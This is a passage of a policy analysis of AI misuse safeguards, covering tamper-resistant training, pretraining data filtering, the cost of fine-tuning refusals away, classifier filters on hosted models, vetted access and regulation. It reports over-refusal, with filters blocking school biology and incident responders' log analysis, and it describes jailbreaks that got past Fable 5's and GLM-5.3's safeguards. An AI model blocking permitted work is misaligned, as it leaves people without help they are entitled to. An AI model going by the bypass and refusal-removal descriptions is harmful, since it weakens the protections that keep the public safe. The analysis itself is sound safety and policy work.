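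The researchers then fine-tuned a small model with 1.5 billion parameters for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful examples and school mathematics. It answered 18 to 27% of harmful requests on three tests, compared with 39 to 59% for a model with ordinary safety training, and it learned the mathematics about as well. Preparing the model took roughly 1.5 to 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

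PATCHER's protection weakened when there were more fine-tuning data or when the data came from an unfamiliar source. In one test with data from an unfamiliar source, the model answered 71% of the requests, only slightly fewer than the 76% answered by a model with ordinary safety training. A developer can't know which data other people will use, so this result is a better guide to what would happen after release than PATCHER's more favourable ones.

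### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini got Dahlgren and Muhamed's highest score, although it had no special defence. They suggest that its carefully produced training data may be the reason, which might also help explain why Phi models have become rarer among uncensored models. However, the test favours any small model that learned little biology in training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the effect of training data by training several models from scratch, some with text related to biological weapons and some without. They used a language model to list telling terms from 24,453 documents on dangerous biology. A simple program searched the training data for those terms and kept the documents that contained fewer than two, which were more than 90% of the total. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts,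 could then pick out harmless documents among the rest.

For the main part of pretraining, the researchers dropped every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents, many of them harmless. They used the classifier only in a shorter final phase, where they compared it with the cruder filter. All the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

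Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The usual multiple-choice test of dangerous biology was easy to game, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model could not compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance in that format. The researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities such as general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

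The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The filter's effect lasted for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as the effect of defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore any of the dangerous knowledge, though it quickly undid one of those later defences. A customer who adapts a filtered model to office work is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

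### When the user supplies the missing text

A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still use them when they are in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they had learned from the rest of their training data how to find answers in a passage, and the filter did not weaken that skill.

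An additional defence, which scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes dangerous biology, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But that defence is added after pretraining, and fine-tuning weakened it. None of the combinations of defences the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model may add little. But a model connected to a search engine could find passages that a novice would never think to look for. Casper and colleagues expect a model without expert knowledge to search less well, as a human novice does, but they knew of no direct test of this. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still lists online retrieval among the ways a model can gain a capability that its training left out.

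### Why filtering suits knowledge better than skills

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is in documents that a developer can identify and most users don't need. Facts about altering a particular virus, for example, appear mostly in specialist papers. But a model learns programming from a vast amount of ordinary code, and the same skill is used to attack computer systems and to repair them. Removing enough code to prevent hacking would also ruin the model as a programming assistant. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can restrict hacking without harming the defence of computer systems.

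They also conclude that filtering has not produced lasting results for general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce insults or comply with harmful requests. A model can combine ordinary words into an insult even if it has seen few insults. Filtering has also not produced lasting results for some very narrow scientific topics. Its successes so far involve whole fields of knowledge, and they depend on how well the developer filters the data. For example, one filter that OpenAI tried on its open-weight model gpt-oss had little effect.

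Models can also learn unwanted capabilities from small fragments of text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Deleting every document that contained French would have removed far more English than French. Rathi and Radford therefore removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document.

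In the experiments, medicine was a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and the models had up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained on token-filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and was slightly weaker in biology, but it was not noticeably worse in more distant subjects.

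After token filtering, restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as it did after a leading method for erasing knowledge from a finished model. After document filtering, it took only one and a half times as much. The token-filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, probably because it only had to recognise a subject it had never been trained on.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a model can partly regain a skill from related data. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. They then fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. This closed 63% of the gap between it and the original unfiltered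 model in predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. The fine-tuned model still did worse than an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning.

### What it costs to undo a safeguard

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps, which are a poor unit because their size varies between experiments. Each step in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment used 16 passages of text, while each step in the PATCHER tests used four examples and updated a much smaller model. Monetary cost is easier to compare, and it is also what C measures in the earlier inequality.

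Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take about ten hours on one advanced chip and cost $50, for someone who already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. Computing for their own largest protein model, which has three billion parameters, cost $47 to $79. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. By this measure, PATCHER's 2,000 steps on a small model would cost less than a dollar.

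C matters only relative to the cheapest other way to get the same ability. If a comparable unprotected model is available, people will switch to it before they spend much on removing a safeguard, so strengthening the safeguard beyond the point where they would switch adds nothing. Even without such a model, nobody would pay more to remove a safeguard than to train a new model without one. Tamirisa and colleagues set the same limit by excluding attackers who can afford a large share of the original pretraining.

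We can estimate this limit for the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and Maiwald and colleagues give a price for computing.

| Way to get the missing biology in a model of this size | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|
| Download a similar model without the filter | Almost nothing |
| Fine-tune the filtered model on the missing text | $50 |
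| Train an unfiltered model from scratch | $75,000 |

The top row describes a real case, because O'Brien and colleagues published the unfiltered version for other researchers to study. Publishing a model this weak does little harm, but it means that the filter protects nothing in practice. Even if every unfiltered model of this quality disappeared, undoing the filter would still be 1,500 times cheaper than training a new model.

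Undoing a filter probably costs more for larger models. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, restoring a model with 650 million parameters cost about $15, roughly a quarter of the cost for the model with three billion. If the 1,500-to-1 ratio of training cost to restoration cost also held for a leading model that cost $300 million to train, undoing its filter would cost about $200,000. This is a very rough extrapolation from small models, but it suggests that filtering could make removal too expensive for a hobbyist, though not for a government or a rich criminal group.

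As with cracked games, only one person has to do the work of restoring a model, because everyone else can copy the result. That work would still deter people who had to act in secret, such as a small group planning an attack, if nobody else had a reason to publish a restored model. But many biologists would have a legitimate reason to want one.

These figures don't include the work of finding and preparing the missing text. For viral proteins this takes little work, because most of the data are public. But Maiwald and colleagues' models needed data on a particular family of viruses to predict its sequences well, and data on other families were not enough. Where the data are still scarce or private, restricting access to them could therefore do more to hinder removal than further changes to the model. Maiwald and colleagues suggest combining such restrictions with filtering.

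## Keeping the model on the developer's servers

Anyone who wants to restore a model's missing knowledge or remove its refusals needs the weights, which users of a hosted model never get.

Hosting changes most of the terms in the earlier inequality. The cost C recurs because the developer can change a safeguard for everyone at once. Server records raise p, the chance of being caught, and the penalty F now includes losing the account.

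### Four layers

Refusal training is the innermost layer, and open-weight models have it too. Developers don't rely on it alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes "defense in depth", which combines the model's training with isolated computing environments, safeguards that block requests, and monitoring.

The next layer is filters on requests and answers. On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters it calls classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for misuse. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. This fallback lowers B, the benefit of a bypass, much as a slow mode does on a factory machine. A user whose harmless request triggers a filter still gets an answer, so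 a bypass would gain that user only the difference between the two models.

The filters also stop some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and compares several kinds of bypass. A minor bypass gets a request past the filter but stays within the margin, so it yields nothing dangerous. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a range of harmful behaviour. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours before the launch, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

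Account monitoring is meant to catch misuse that shows up only across many requests. To detect such misuse, Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days. In September, the company reported stopping attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. Such reports show that monitoring catches some misuse, but not how much it misses. Losing an account is also a small penalty for someone who has many. Anthropic says people who copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts.

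The remaining layer applies when a developer lets customers fine-tune a hosted model. The developer can screen the customers' training examples, but Qi and colleagues found with the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo that ordinary examples can weaken refusals too, so the developer also has to test the fine-tuned model. The filters on requests and answers can stay in place however fine-tuning changes the model.

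### How often filters stop harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, and sending them to a weaker model is a milder form of it. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions, counting both harmful and harmless requests.

An outside test found much higher rates in some subjects. The test, reported in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, sent the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions through Anthropic's coding tool, 15 from each of eight subjects.

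| Subject | Questions Fable 5's filters blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

In total, the filters blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The rate is higher than Anthropic's 5% because the tester deliberately chose several subjects close to the dangerous ones, whereas most sessions have nothing to do with biology. The sample was small, but the filters blocked school biology more often than virology, so they were clearly not separating coursework from research. *Anthropic's Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards (2026)* confirms that the company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because the alternative was delaying the release by weeks or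 months.

If misuse is rare, even a fairly accurate filter will mostly stop harmless sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 sessions in a million involve serious misuse. A filter that stops 95 of them and 5% of the harmless sessions will stop about 50,000 harmless sessions, more than 500 for each case of misuse. If it stopped only 1% of the harmless sessions, there would still be about 105 for each case of misuse it stopped.

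Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. In the company's own testing, an August update reduced biology-related redirections by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that with Fable 5.1, users of the coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that lets the new version look for software vulnerabilities, but not write code to exploit them. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

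### Repairing a bypass

The driver-monitoring cases suggested that a safeguard lasts longer if its maker can keep updating it. Within days of Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers found a way round its cybersecurity filters and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one of them. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

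This supports the prediction, though it is one bypass and the figure comes from the developer. The model was also offline for most of that time, so the developer did not have to keep up with people using the bypass while repairing it. The leak was small too, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

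The new filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A developer can tighten a filter in days but may need months to make it precise again. Anthropic says that making any model completely resistant to bypasses is probably impossible, so it will repeatedly have to choose between leaving a bypass open and blocking more harmless requests.

### When the filters stop defenders

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that offers open-weight models for download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with leading hosted models, but the models' filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would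 usually take days.

This is displacement, but the people who left were defenders. An ordinary open-weight model could do what they needed, so they did not need an uncensored model or a bypass. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have an open-weight model ready before an incident. It also said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

False alarms therefore reduced use of the developers' models somewhat, but they did not turn this customer against safeguards in general. Faulty sensors did more political damage to diesel controls. Anthropic was still under pressure, and it presented the changes in Fable 5.1 partly as a response to customers' complaints. It first relaxed the biology filters for everyday health and school questions, while keeping them for professional research. This fits the seat-belt interlock case, which suggested that developers would first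 relax the refusals that interrupt the most ordinary work.

Another episode fits that prediction less well. Fable 5 launched with a hidden limit on its use for AI research. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic walked the limit back within about a day, after a backlash from researchers and developers. The company told Fortune that its restrictions did not affect "the vast majority of coding and ML work". Evidently, a restriction that few users encounter can still provoke a backlash, in this case perhaps because it was secret.

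### Wider access for vetted users

Developers try to keep such users by loosening the filters for people they have checked. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders get fewer refusals when they analyse malware, look for vulnerabilities or check fixes. A smaller group, responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, can try a more permissive model for authorised attacks, such as penetration tests.

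Vetting creates a new weak point, because a thief who takes over an approved account gets its privileges. OpenAI therefore requires members to use login methods that resist phishing. The safeguards also still block vetted defenders from getting help with tasks such as stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems.

Anthropic offers vetted users Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards. It has one programme for people who defend computer systems and another for life scientists. Anthropic developed the life sciences programme with the US government and had enrolled only the first participants when it released the model in September. At that point Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations, so a virologist in Kenya had no approved way to use it. OpenAI has admitted more people. According to Neowin, it opened an earlier cybersecurity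 model to thousands of developers.

The machine guards and the Xbox's developer mode suggested that an approved route would draw legitimate users away from bypasses. There is little evidence yet that these programmes do so. OpenAI's announcement quotes satisfied partners such as Cisco and Intel, but partners could be satisfied even if skilled people were still looking for bypasses. A better test would be to compare how many bypasses such people find or publish before and after they get access.

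The Hugging Face incident is the closest thing to a test, and the approved route did not help. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, argued that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way to work around the safeguards. She overstated the case, because OpenAI's programme had covered malware analysis since at least May. But someone whose servers are under attack can't wait for an application to be processed, and a route that a security chief doesn't know of, or doesn't think fits an emergency, won't keep many people from going elsewhere.

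Some people attack locks for fun, as the Xbox surveys showed, and permissive access won't satisfy them. Anthropic has given them another outlet, a programme for security researchers to report bypasses of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. The company learns of the bypasses early enough to block them.

### Holding a model back

A developer that doubts its filters can also choose not to release a model. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic was using a stronger model heavily internally and had no plans to release it. At the time, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model. OpenAI later concluded in *Path to Astra* that, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules therefore required stronger safeguards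 for Astra.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of its most advanced new models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as letting safety and security measures keep pace with development. In June the company had instead chosen to release a model early with crude filters and refine them later.

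The pause is some evidence against a simple version of the prediction about false alarms. Commercial pressure led Anthropic to narrow its filters, but not to release each new model with whatever filters it had. It is unclear how long the company will hold out, since its competitors are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to bind all of them. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them.

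### Who controls the switch

Keeping a model on central servers also lets a few people control everyone else's use of it. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5, after learning of the Amazon researchers' bypass. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it cut off everybody until 1 July. Agencies in the same government department had tested and approved Fable 5 in the days before its release, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Customers had no warning, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security and technology industries.

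The reasons for using this power can go beyond preventing crime. Fortune (2026) reports that when the government lifted the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure the model had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic likewise gave national security as one reason for its limits on AI research, saying it did not want to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. People in other countries may reasonably object to depending on a tool whose limits are set by an American company and its government.

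Anthropic replies that governments should act through a lasting, transparent process, with rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Such rules would make arbitrary shutdowns less likely, but the ability to shut off a model would remain. That ability also lets a developer block a dangerous bypass for everyone, so removing it to prevent abuse would remove the protection too. Competition between hosts makes users less vulnerable to a shutdown, as does the option of running an open-weight model, at least for those who don't need the strongest one.

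Monitoring also reduces privacy. A hospital or law firm may be unable to let an outside company keep its requests for 30 days. Anthropic says it logs every time a person looks at the stored data, deletes nearly all of it after 30 days and doesn't train models on it. It has also designed a system for business customers that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls and, by default, has the customer's own staff do any human review. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. These options address the privacy concern reasonably well for large companies, but private individuals don't have them.

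### Once the weights are out

None of these outer layers protects a copy that someone else runs, whether the developer published the weights or a thief stole them. The only safeguards left in the copy are the refusal training and any gaps in the model's knowledge. Closing a thief's account doesn't stop him, because he can run the model without one.

A safeguard on a hosted model lasts only as long as the weights stay secure. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said no theft or other security incident had prompted the delay.

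Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything, through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. Fable 5's filters screen for this, and Anthropic strengthened its defences in the next version. Whoever trains such a copy holds its weights and can publish them without the original's safeguards.

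## Restricting the supply of modified models

A developer can't change a model once other people hold the weights, but governments and hosting sites can still act against whoever modifies, distributes or sells it. US regulators took this approach with sellers of diesel defeat devices. How well it would work for AI depends on who is legally responsible for an uncensored model and on what its users would switch to if it disappeared.

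### Who answers for an uncensored model

Up to four parties may help bring an uncensored model to the public: the original developer, the person who modified it, the site that hosts it and the company that builds an application on it. The European Union's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* defines as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, they must also assess and reduce its risks.

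| Party | Position under the Commission's reading | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Provider | Cannot recall copies |
| Modifier | Provider only after a very large modification | Often anonymous and unpaid |
| Hosting site | Not a provider merely because it stores the model | Can delete its own copy only |
| Application builder | Can become the provider if the developer has excluded use in the EU | Has customers and income, so easier to find |

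The law firm Freshfields notes that a developer remains the provider even when someone else's site hosts the model. The exception for application builders comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

These rules don't settle who is liable when someone uses an uncensored model to help commit a crime. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover only the AI Act, not liability law.

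### Why a compute threshold misses the removal of refusals

Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. A worked example shows how far this is from what removing refusals requires. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train gpt-oss-120b, so the threshold for that model is about 1.6 × 10²⁴. Suppose someone fine-tunes it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, a hundred times as many examples as were enough to weaken refusals in some experiments. At six operations per parameter for each token, the work comes to

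6 × 120 billion × 10 million ≈ 7 × 10¹⁸ operations

The modifier could repeat this more than 200,000 times before reaching the threshold. If a modifier can't find out how much compute the original model took, the guidelines substitute a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary models, which is still more than 4,000 times what this modification needs. Even undoing the data filter in *Deep Ignorance*, a much bigger job, took about 0.05% of the original training compute.

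Lowering the threshold would not fix this. A hospital that adapts a model to its records may well use more computing power than a hobbyist who removes its refusals, so any threshold low enough to cover the hobbyist would also cover the hospital. Compute roughly measures how much a modifier adds to a model, whereas removing refusals mostly exposes what the model could already do.

The Commission had a good reason to set the threshold high. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that many European businesses modify existing models and that those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened". The threshold is only an indicator. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's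 generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could argue that removing refusals changes the risk, and the EU's Court of Justice could agree, since the guidelines aren't binding. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

Even a modifier who counted as a provider would have light duties in most cases. The Commission asks modifiers to document only their changes and the new training data, so someone could describe how he had removed a model's refusals and still publish the result. The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, but Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 and several other open-weight models of 2025 and early 2026 was between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the level at which the Act presumes such risk. The Commission can still designate individual models below that level.

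American emissions law uses a more suitable test. It forbids parts whose principal effect is to bypass an emissions control. A similar rule for AI would cover a model modified mainly to remove its refusals, but not a clinical assistant that lost some refusals by accident. The purpose would be easy to prove while producers advertise their models as uncensored, but the rule would give them a reason to stop, which would make proof harder.

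Recent American laws mostly regulate large developers or harmful output. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 20 times the number used to train gpt-oss-120b. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also regulates developers of the largest models. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, regardless of which model made them. None of the three makes it an offence to strip refusals from a downloaded model. Section 1201's ban on bypassing digital locks also fits poorly, because a developer who publishes the weights has put no lock on them.

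### Licences and hosting sites

A licence could forbid removing safeguards, but many of the strongest open-weight models come with permissive terms. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute it. A stricter licence would help only if the developer could find the violator and were willing to sue. Some developers use licences to protect their revenue. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China describe new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

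Hosting sites are easier to find than the people who modify models. The largest site has hosted thousands of models openly labelled uncensored, so in practice it has not treated removing refusals as enough reason to delete a model. If it started doing so, the immediate effect could be large, because three accounts made about half of the repackaged copies. Users would then have to search elsewhere, but many of these models are already on other sites.

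A ban would also change how producers describe their models, so the host could no longer rely on labels and would have to test uploads with harmful requests. Testing would be feasible, but it would also flag research models that never had refusal training and commercial models that lost their refusals by accident. The host would have to decide whether to delete those too.

### When OxyContin became harder to crush

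Researchers have measured displacement most carefully in a case from medicine. OxyContin is a painkiller that releases an opioid over 12 hours when swallowed whole. Many people crushed the original pill to release the whole dose at once and get high. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped supplying the old one. The new pill still relieved pain, so patients lost very little. Some users got round the safeguard, but only with considerable effort. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, according to a national survey.

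Over the same period, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after changing little for a decade. To find out whether the new pill had caused this, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states where misuse of OxyContin had been common with states where it had been rare. The new pill should have affected the first group more, whereas anything that happened nationwide should have affected both. In simplified form, they estimated

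heroin deaths(s, t) = state(s) + year(t) + β × misuse(s) × after(t)

Here misuse(s) is the rate of OxyContin misuse in state s before the change, and after(t) is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The state terms account for lasting differences between states, and the year terms account for national trends. β is the extra rise in heroin deaths for each percentage point of earlier misuse.

Heroin deaths followed almost the same path in both groups of states before 2010, then began to diverge in the year after the change. Each percentage-point reduction in misuse due to the new pill came with 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Total overdose deaths did not fall. The result held when the researchers left out Florida, which had cracked down on clinics that prescribed opioids freely, and when they allowed for states' prescription-monitoring programmes. Earlier misuse of OxyContin predicted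 the rise in heroin deaths, but earlier misuse of painkillers in general did not.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. Heroin deaths grew more in places where heroin and opioids had already been easier to get. The researchers concluded that each opioid death the reformulation prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

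The size of the effect is disputed. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the new pill may explain as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. A 2016 review by Compton and colleagues argued that it was not the main cause, because heroin use had begun to rise earlier. Alpert and colleagues accept that deaths rose slightly from 2007, but reply that this doesn't explain the sudden break in the trend in 2010. The 80% estimate is less certain than the break, because it extrapolates from differences between states to the whole country. Still, two studies with different methods found no fall in total deaths, which is the most important result for judging the safeguard.

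Total deaths can stay level even if most people don't switch. Let s be the share of deterred users who move to a substitute, and h the harm the substitute does relative to the original. The safeguard then prevents a fraction

1 − s × h

of the harm those users would otherwise have caused. In a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment, 33% said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had chosen heroin, which makes about 23% of the whole group. If that share applied generally, heroin would have to be only about four times as deadly as misused OxyContin to cancel the benefit.

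The substitute for an AI model is usually a slightly weaker model, so h should be near or below 1, and displacement alone is unlikely to make matters worse. An exception is a move from a hosted model to a downloaded one, because nobody can monitor the user or close his account. The share who switch could be far higher than 23%, since downloading another model is legal and carries none of heroin's risks.

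### How close the substitutes are

The gap between open-weight and hosted models indicates how much a user loses by switching to an open-weight model. Researchers usually express it in months, by finding when hosted models first reached the level that the best open-weight model has now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such measurements. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* tested hacking ability. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

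| Measurement | Months behind hosted models |
|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 3 |
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | 4–6 |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | 8–10 |
| Hacking, models from January to September 2025 (AISI) | 6–10 |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 (AISI) | 4–7 |
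| Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 |

Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so private benchmarks are probably a better guide to unfamiliar work. The last two rows don't show that the gap in hacking has widened again, because the two organisations used different tests.

The House report argues that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. It relies partly on Anthropic, whose paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. That five-month gap is close enough to Epoch AI's six to seven months that the choice of test could explain the difference.

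People who want to misuse these models may not need a modified copy. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI had a similar experience with earlier Chinese models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers simply asked again. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had added filters and monitoring to GLM-5.3, but someone who runs the weights himself can leave both out. So if a law removed every uncensored model from the internet, an ordinary release that does much the same job would still be available. Anyone could also remove its remaining refusals, which the House report estimates would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

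Switching models can save money. One long hacking test cost AISI about $85 with either of two Claude models, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model made less progress.

American companies already use Chinese models in place of American ones for ordinary work. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid the developers. The committees' Republican chairs concluded that no American developer offered the same combination of price, performance and flexibility, and called for a national effort to build an American alternative. These companies want cheap customer service, so their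 choices are evidence of the models' quality and cost rather than of misuse. Companies like these would also bear much of the burden if Congress restricted open-weight models in general. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

There is less evidence of harm than of capability. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). That is a short time, and victims often don't know which model an attacker used. In late September and early October, an intruder breached several large South Korean financial institutions. The House report cites public accounts that he used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

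### What one developer's safeguard is worth

A safeguard stops protecting the public when someone removes it or when a comparable model appears without it, whichever comes first. If D is how long the safeguard lasts and G is the time until such a substitute appears, the period of protection is

T = min(D, G)

The durations in this table are invented.

| Situation | D, months | G, months | T, months |
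|---|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguard, one developer acts alone | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Strong safeguard, one developer acts alone | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Weak safeguards, all developers act together | 0.5 | 24 | 0.5 |
| Strong safeguards, all developers act together | 24 | 24 | 24 |

For the developer of a leading hosted model, D can be long and G is the gap in the earlier table. On current figures, its safeguards against hacking therefore provide about four to seven months before others can get similar help elsewhere. AISI describes this as time for defenders to prepare. For a developer of open-weight models, G is only its lead over other open-weight developers. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, G is zero and a stronger safeguard adds almost nothing, however well it resists tampering.

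Joint action would lengthen G, but it needs many participants. *Red Lines (2026)* counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights. Suppose they and one American company agreed not to release models above a certain level of hacking ability without a strong safeguard, and each had an independent 90% chance of complying. The chance that all eight complied would be 0.9⁸, or 43%.

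A partial agreement would still help if the developers who stayed out were behind. If the best of them trailed the participants by five months, users would wait five months longer for an unprotected model. But developers would be under strong pressure to stay out or leave, because one with fewer restrictions could attract users frustrated by the others' restrictions. Z.ai has already promoted GLM-5.3 as an alternative to Anthropic's restricted Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools.

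There are slight signs of restraint. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted partners tested the model, and the House report says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. However, an agreement could cover only future releases. People can keep using GLM-5.3, so strong safeguards on later models would protect only against capabilities that GLM-5.3 lacks.

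## Slowing most users and stopping every user

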